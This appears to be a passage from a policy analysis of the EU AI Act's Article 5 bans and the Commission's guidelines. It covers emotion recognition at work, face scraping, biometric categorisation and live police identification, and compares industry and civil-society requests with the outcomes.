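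Predictions about places, such as a map of likely burglaries, are generally allowed too, as are predictions about companies and administrative offences. But a place-based system can come under the ban if it uses the crime rate in someone's neighbourhood to profile that person.

### Who is responsible for misuse

In 2023, DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to be able to assign duties, particularly by contract, to whoever was best suited to fulfil them. It argued that deployers of general-purpose AI were best placed to meet the Act's full requirements, and that providers should support them with documentation and information. These proposals concerned the Act's requirements generally, not Article 5 in particular.

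The European Commission adopts the same basic principle for the bans, that each company should take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system. But it expects more than documentation from providers. They must not market a system, including a general-purpose one, that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way or be used directly for a banned practice. They should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse where feasible and proportionate, and prohibit banned uses in their contracts.

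Suppose a shop licenses a general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to deceive customers into taking ruinous loans. The shop is responsible as the deployer, whatever its contract says, and must not bypass the provider's safeguards. The provider's responsibility depends on whether it could reasonably have foreseen this misuse and what it did to prevent it. It would have a good defence if it had tested the chatbot for manipulative behaviour, restricted such uses and added effective safeguards, but not if it had only added a sentence to its terms of use.

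The Commission is more lenient where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, as with crime prediction, because the provider may not know what its customer is doing. The main measures available to the provider may then be clear instructions and restrictions on use. The Commission expects the provider to act if it learns of misuse, but does not require it to monitor all its customers' activities.

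The Commission partly met industry's request. It recognises that a provider cannot control everything, but does not let the provider transfer all responsibility to the customer. This is reasonable, because a shop that buys a chatbot usually cannot retrain it or change its built-in safeguards. However, providers still cannot tell in advance from the phrase "feasible and proportionate" how much protection is enough.

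DIGITALEUROPE's 2023 request to exempt product-oriented research was partly met. A developer may experiment with manipulative techniques before releasing a product, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

### Exact boundaries and the risk of evasion

The argument for exact boundaries is legal certainty. The fines are so high that a company unsure whether a fraud check counts as social scoring may abandon it, even if the check is lawful and protects customers. The usual reply is that a company is unlikely to meet every condition of a ban by accident. This is convincing for manipulation, because significant harm is a demanding condition, though a company can break that ban without intending to. It is less convincing for social scoring, because an extra inspection can count as unfavourable treatment and much depends on whether two social contexts are "unrelated".

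Civil society groups, by contrast, were concerned about gaps that could endanger fundamental rights. Before the guidelines appeared, the Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis joined more than 25 organisations, academics and other experts in a statement about such gaps. Exact boundaries can create them, because a company that knows where a ban begins can design its product to stay just outside it. The company might delete its scores every week to avoid evaluating people "over a certain period of time", or add one trivial fact to a crime prediction so that it no longer rests "solely" on profiling.

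The European Commission anticipates both tactics. It tells authorities to consider all the circumstances when assessing the period of time, and it disregards additional evidence that is not meaningful. It also extends the crime prediction ban to some private companies so that the police cannot avoid it by outsourcing the work. Defenders of narrow bans can also argue that a practice just outside Article 5 may still break data protection, consumer or discrimination law.

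These warnings against evasion make the bans less predictable, but a rule can be both precise and hard to evade. The Consumer Credit Directive's exclusion of social network data is one example, since a lender has either used such data or not. Similar lists for fraud checks and insurance would give companies more certainty without making the ban on social scoring easier to evade. Manipulation is harder to define this way, because the same message can ruin one customer without harming another.

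## The bans on emotion recognition and other biometric uses

The remaining bans, Article 5(1)(e) to (h), concern what AI systems can be used to learn from people's faces, voices and bodies. The ban on live identification mainly affects the police, and the ban on face scraping mainly affects a small number of specialised companies. Emotion recognition, however, is a feature of ordinary software for call centres, recruitment and video meetings. The law firm Bird & Bird reports in its commentary, *New EU AI Act guidelines*, that businesses are paying particular attention to this ban. CEPS found that emotion recognition and biometric categorisation were among respondents' main concerns in the consultation.

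In October 2023, DIGITALEUROPE wanted the bans on emotion recognition and biometric identification to be "targeted", so that companies could offer useful applications under the rules for high-risk systems. It called the Parliament's proposed ban on emotion recognition "overly broad" and named three uses worth protecting: monitoring the fatigue or vital signs of pilots and drivers, spotting aggression on public transport, and helping responders with emergency calls.

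The final Act largely follows this approach. Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, emotion recognition is high-risk but legal, unless it breaks another ban or law.

### The tests for emotion recognition

Like the earlier bans, this one applies only if someone markets the system, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it. The system must also infer an emotion or an intention. The European Commission interprets these terms broadly, so a company cannot avoid the ban by describing anger as an "attitude". But physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, and detecting an expression is not enough. For example, a broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that infers they are happy is recognising emotions.

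The ban therefore does not cover a system that detects that a lorry driver is tired and suggests a break. The high-risk rules for emotion recognition do not cover it either, so DIGITALEUROPE got slightly more than it asked for on this point.

The next condition is that the inference is based on biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention it, but the European Commission takes it from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" so that the ban and the high-risk rules cover the same technology. Biometric data here includes a person's gait, heartbeat and way of typing, and unlike under EU data protection law, it need not be capable of identifying anyone. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes devices that collect such data from employees, including smart earbuds, headbands built into hard hats, and chest straps that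 measure breathing and heart rate variability.

Written text is not biometric data, so an employer could use software to search staff emails for signs of resentment without breaking this ban, but could not use it to look for the same resentment in the way people type. The Commission's example is milder, a program that assesses the tone of an article, but the same reasoning applies to the email search. The distinction will make little sense to employees, whose emails may reveal more about them than their typing does. It is also open to legal challenge, because a court could apply Article 5(1)(f) as written, and its words cover any AI system that infers emotions at work.

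The Commission held this view before it received any answers to its consultation. In the questionnaire that Access Now completed, it had already limited the ban on emotion recognition to systems that use biometric data and had excluded fatigue and smiles. Industry groups' answers therefore did not produce these limits, though the groups may have welcomed them.

The ban also depends on the setting. The European Commission defines a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or another organisation, including a car or a shop. The ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Educational institutions can be public or private and can teach people of any age, in person or online. Someone learning a language privately may use an app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. Exam software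 may track students' eyes to catch cheating, provided it does not also infer that they are anxious.

The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education has an exception for medical or safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An employer may measure anxiety in people who work with dangerous chemicals if no less intrusive method would work, but may not use the results to judge their performance. The exception does not cover general monitoring of stress, or software meant to detect burnout or depression.

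The Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements. It does not explain whether a company doctor may use such a device on staff if it is designed to diagnose depression. Elsewhere it says the ban does not cover medical practitioners' use of emotion recognition during examinations. The answer may therefore depend on whether a doctor is examining a patient or an employer is screening its workforce.

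### One voice analyser in a call centre

An energy company's call centre might install software that measures the pitch, volume and speed of speech and labels the speaker "calm", "impatient" or "angry". This software infers emotions such as anger from voices, which are biometric data, so whether its use is banned depends on whose voice it analyses and why.

Article 5(1)(f) does not apply if a company analyses its customers' emotions, because the customers are not at work. The European Commission gives the example of a system that helps employees cope with angry callers. The system is still high-risk, and the company could break the ban on manipulation if it used customers' moods to push them into ruinous contracts.

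Every call also has an employee on the line. The Commission accepts that a system aimed at the public will sometimes capture employees too, but it expects deployers to take precautions and make sure this does not harm them. A call centre can usually avoid the problem by recording the two voices separately and analysing only the customer's.

If the company instead uses the software to find out which employees sound irritated, it breaks the ban. A good motive, such as offering support to stressed staff, does not exempt the company, because the medical and safety exception does not cover general stress monitoring.

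In the third case, an employee practises difficult calls and gets feedback from the software. The Commission allows this if the results do not reach the people responsible for HR and cannot affect the employee's assessment, promotion or working relationship. In a small team, where the supervisor who coaches staff also writes their appraisals, the employer may be able to meet these conditions only if the employee alone sees the results.

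This permission for training has no clear basis in Article 5(1)(f), whose only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. The best argument for it is that the ban exists because employers have power over employees, and that power matters less if the employer cannot use the results. A court might accept this argument or hold the Commission to the wording. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, so companies had no decisions to guide them.

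### DIGITALEUROPE's requests and the Commission's answers

The table lists DIGITALEUROPE's 2023 requests alongside the outcome. It also includes three common types of business software that the association made no request about in that paper.

| Use | DIGITALEUROPE's request (2023) | Outcome in the Act and the guidelines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition in general | Ban less and rely more on the high-risk rules | The ban covers only work and education | Met |
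| Detecting tiredness in pilots and drivers | Allow it | Fatigue is not an emotion | Met |
| Detecting aggression on public transport | Allow it | Outside the ban if staff are not the target | Met |
| Supporting emergency call handlers | Allow it | Voice monitors that analyse emergency calls are outside the ban | Met |
| Medical purposes beyond therapy, such as diagnosis and prevention | Exempt them | Medical reasons are exempt, but screening staff for burnout or depression is not | Partly met |
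| Text analysis | None | Outside the ban | No request |
| Call centres | None | Customers may be analysed; staff may not, except in training | No request |
| Video-meeting tools | None | Banned if they infer employees' emotions from voices or faces | No request |

The European Commission bans tools that use voices and images to monitor a team's emotional tone in video meetings, even though it acknowledges that their usual purpose is to raise social awareness and prevent conflict. A tool that analysed only the written transcript would probably be legal, so a software company could keep much of the feature by switching to text.

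A provider might also argue that its tool reports only the mood of the whole meeting. The Commission accepts a similar argument for crowds, where a system can measure the general noise and mood without inferring any particular person's emotions. The argument is unlikely to work for a meeting of five people if the tool infers how each of them feels and then averages the results.

### Objections to the exceptions

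Access Now wanted the safety exception to cover only fatigue detection. But fatigue is not an emotion, as Access Now itself pointed out, so the exception would exempt nothing from the ban. The legislators must have meant the exception to permit something, and non-binding guidelines cannot remove it.

Access Now's stronger objection is that emotion recognition is pseudoscience. Recital 44 of the Act also expresses "serious concerns" about its scientific basis, partly because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations. Software that cannot reliably distinguish anger from excitement is poorly suited to safety uses. Access Now considered aggression detection the most dangerous kind of emotion recognition because there is evidence of racial bias and a false alarm can bring someone into contact with the police.

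Industry replies, as DIGITALEUROPE did in 2023, that such systems can be useful and sometimes save lives, and that the high-risk rules are the right way to control them. But Access Now agreed that the guidelines should protect systems that detect tired drivers, or heart attacks during emergency calls, arguing that these do not recognise emotions at all. The two sides disagreed mainly about aggression.

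The European Commission agreed with industry and excluded systems that recognise aggressive behaviour at stations and stadiums from the ban, even if they also capture security staff. The high-risk rules are meant to ensure that such systems are accurate. But when the bans took effect in February 2025, those rules would not apply for at least another 18 months, so in the meantime the Act neither banned these systems nor required them to be accurate.

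Access Now had more success with recruitment. It cited HireVue, a video-interviewing system that it said discriminated against people with disabilities, including deaf people and stroke survivors. The Commission confirmed that the ban covers emotion recognition during recruitment and the probationary period.

The group also objected that the ban leaves out the police and migration authorities, whose power over people is greatest. It tried to bring iBorderCtrl, a pilot project for judging whether travellers to the EU were telling the truth, under the ban by arguing that the border is the guards' workplace. The Commission's treatment of call-centre customers suggests otherwise, because travellers, like those customers, are not at work. The objection is a good reason to change the law, but the guidelines could not change it.

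The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), another civil society organisation, objected to exceptions at an earlier stage. In its answer of 11 December 2024, it wanted the Commission to presume that all algorithmic and predictive systems fall under the Act, and to require anyone who disagreed to prove otherwise case by case. ECNL warned that developers could escape the Act by converting a neural network into a set of rules that does the same thing.

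Recital 12 excludes only rules "defined solely by natural persons". A company therefore could not use the exclusion to keep monitoring its staff by converting its voice analyser into rules, because an algorithm would have extracted those rules from a trained network. ECNL's presumption would also require companies to prove that even their payroll programs are not AI, the kind of burden DIGITALEUROPE had objected to since 2021.

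### The workplace paper of October 2025

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI in the workplace* (2025) opposes new EU legislation on AI at work, arguing that the AI Act, data protection law and labour law already protect employees. Its main examples include the Act's bans on emotion recognition, social scoring, face scraping and live biometric identification. Two years earlier, the association had called the proposed ban on emotion recognition too broad.

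DIGITALEUROPE's position is consistent, since it had supported targeted bans and the final one was fairly targeted. But it overstates the protection when it writes that the Act "completely prohibits" these technologies. It does not mention the medical and safety exception, and the ban on live identification has little to do with employers because it applies only to law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The ban on emotion recognition also does not stop an employer from analysing the sentiment of staff emails. For protection against that, employees must rely on the other laws that DIGITALEUROPE cites, such as the data protection rule that employers may collect only the personal data they need.

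The paper's argument about timing is reasonable but convenient for DIGITALEUROPE. The association writes that nobody can assess the Act's full effect on the workplace until a couple of years after the high-risk rules apply, which were then due to take effect in August 2026. Four months before the paper, it had proposed later deadlines for these rules, which would also delay the assessment.

It also warns that a new directive would lead to different rules in different countries. The AI Act already allows some differences. The European Commission explains that member states may adopt laws more favourable to workers, such as a ban on emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

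### Face scraping

Article 5(1)(e) bans the marketing or use of AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. DIGITALEUROPE made no request about this ban in 2023.

"Untargeted" means collecting as many faces as possible without looking for particular people. The European Commission adds that posting a photo on social media is not consent to its inclusion in such a database, and that a company cannot evade the ban by scraping one group of people after another. The police may still search for images of a specific suspect. The ban also does not cover collecting faces to train models that generate pictures of fictitious people, because these models do not identify real people.

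Access Now wanted the guidelines to cover Clearview AI and PimEyes, two companies that let users upload a photo and find other pictures of the same person. It saw the Commission's definition of a facial recognition database as a loophole and asked the Commission to delete it. The Commission kept the definition and named neither company, though its main example of a banned practice closely matches Access Now's description of them.

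It then weakened the example by treating a search engine that looks for one person's face on the internet as targeted scraping. This should help only services that run a new internet search each time. A service that compares the photo with a database it collected indiscriminately has already done untargeted scraping. But if it built the database before the ban took effect and no longer expands it through untargeted scraping, only data protection law applies.

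### Biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(g) covers systems that sort people individually by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on this list, so the article does not cover a billboard that chooses advertisements by the viewer's apparent age. It does cover a social network that guesses users' sexual orientation from their photos to sell advertising. This distinction partly addresses BSA's request for clarification to protect legitimate uses in advertising and HR.

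In 2023, DIGITALEUROPE feared that the Parliament's broader ban would outlaw tools that detect child sexual abuse material and deepfakes, but this concern was later addressed. The European Commission expressly allows the police to label and filter suspected abuse images by features such as age, eye colour and scars. The Commission does not discuss deepfakes here, but deciding whether an image is fake does not require inferring any of the traits listed in the ban.

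The Act exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, which developers may need to do to check that a dataset represents all ethnic groups. Access Now argued that this exemption covers only law enforcement and only labels that the data already contains. The Commission rejected the limit to law enforcement and did not adopt the limit to existing labels. The Act's wording permits either view on law enforcement, but the Commission's is more practical because private developers also need to find and correct bias.

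Access Now asked for ethnicity to be treated as race. It had in mind software that the German migration authority uses to check asylum seekers' origins from their dialect. The Commission does not mention dialects. It bans systems that claim to deduce race from a voice, but allows systems that sort people by skin colour. Because skin colour is such an obvious proxy for race, a provider could infer race while claiming to record only skin colour.

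### Live identification by the police

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The ban applies only to use, so companies may still sell such systems under the high-risk rules. It has exceptions for searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and finding suspects of listed serious crimes. The police can rely on these exceptions only if national law allows it, and in principle need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

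DIGITALEUROPE had three requests about biometric identification in 2023:

- **One-to-one verification:** It wanted to keep this outside the ban. Met: an airport gate may compare a traveller's face with the photo in their passport.
- **Uses outside law enforcement:** It wanted the high-risk rules to apply instead of a ban. Met.
- **Public safety:** It wanted to allow identification with safeguards such as human review and judicial supervision. Partly met, because the police need both a national law and one of the three listed reasons.

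Access Now worried that the police could put up posters and then claim that passers-by were actively involved, so the identification was not "remote". The European Commission closed this gap by counting people as actively involved only if they consciously step in front of the camera.

The Commission was less strict than Access Now about what counts as real time. Access Now wanted a search to count as retrospective only after at least 24 hours, whereas the Commission generally considers a delay significant once the person has probably left the place. If someone leaves a metro station at 9:05, the police could search the footage at 9:30 without breaking the ban, although additional safeguards for retrospective identification would apply. Under Access Now's proposal, they would have to wait until the next morning.
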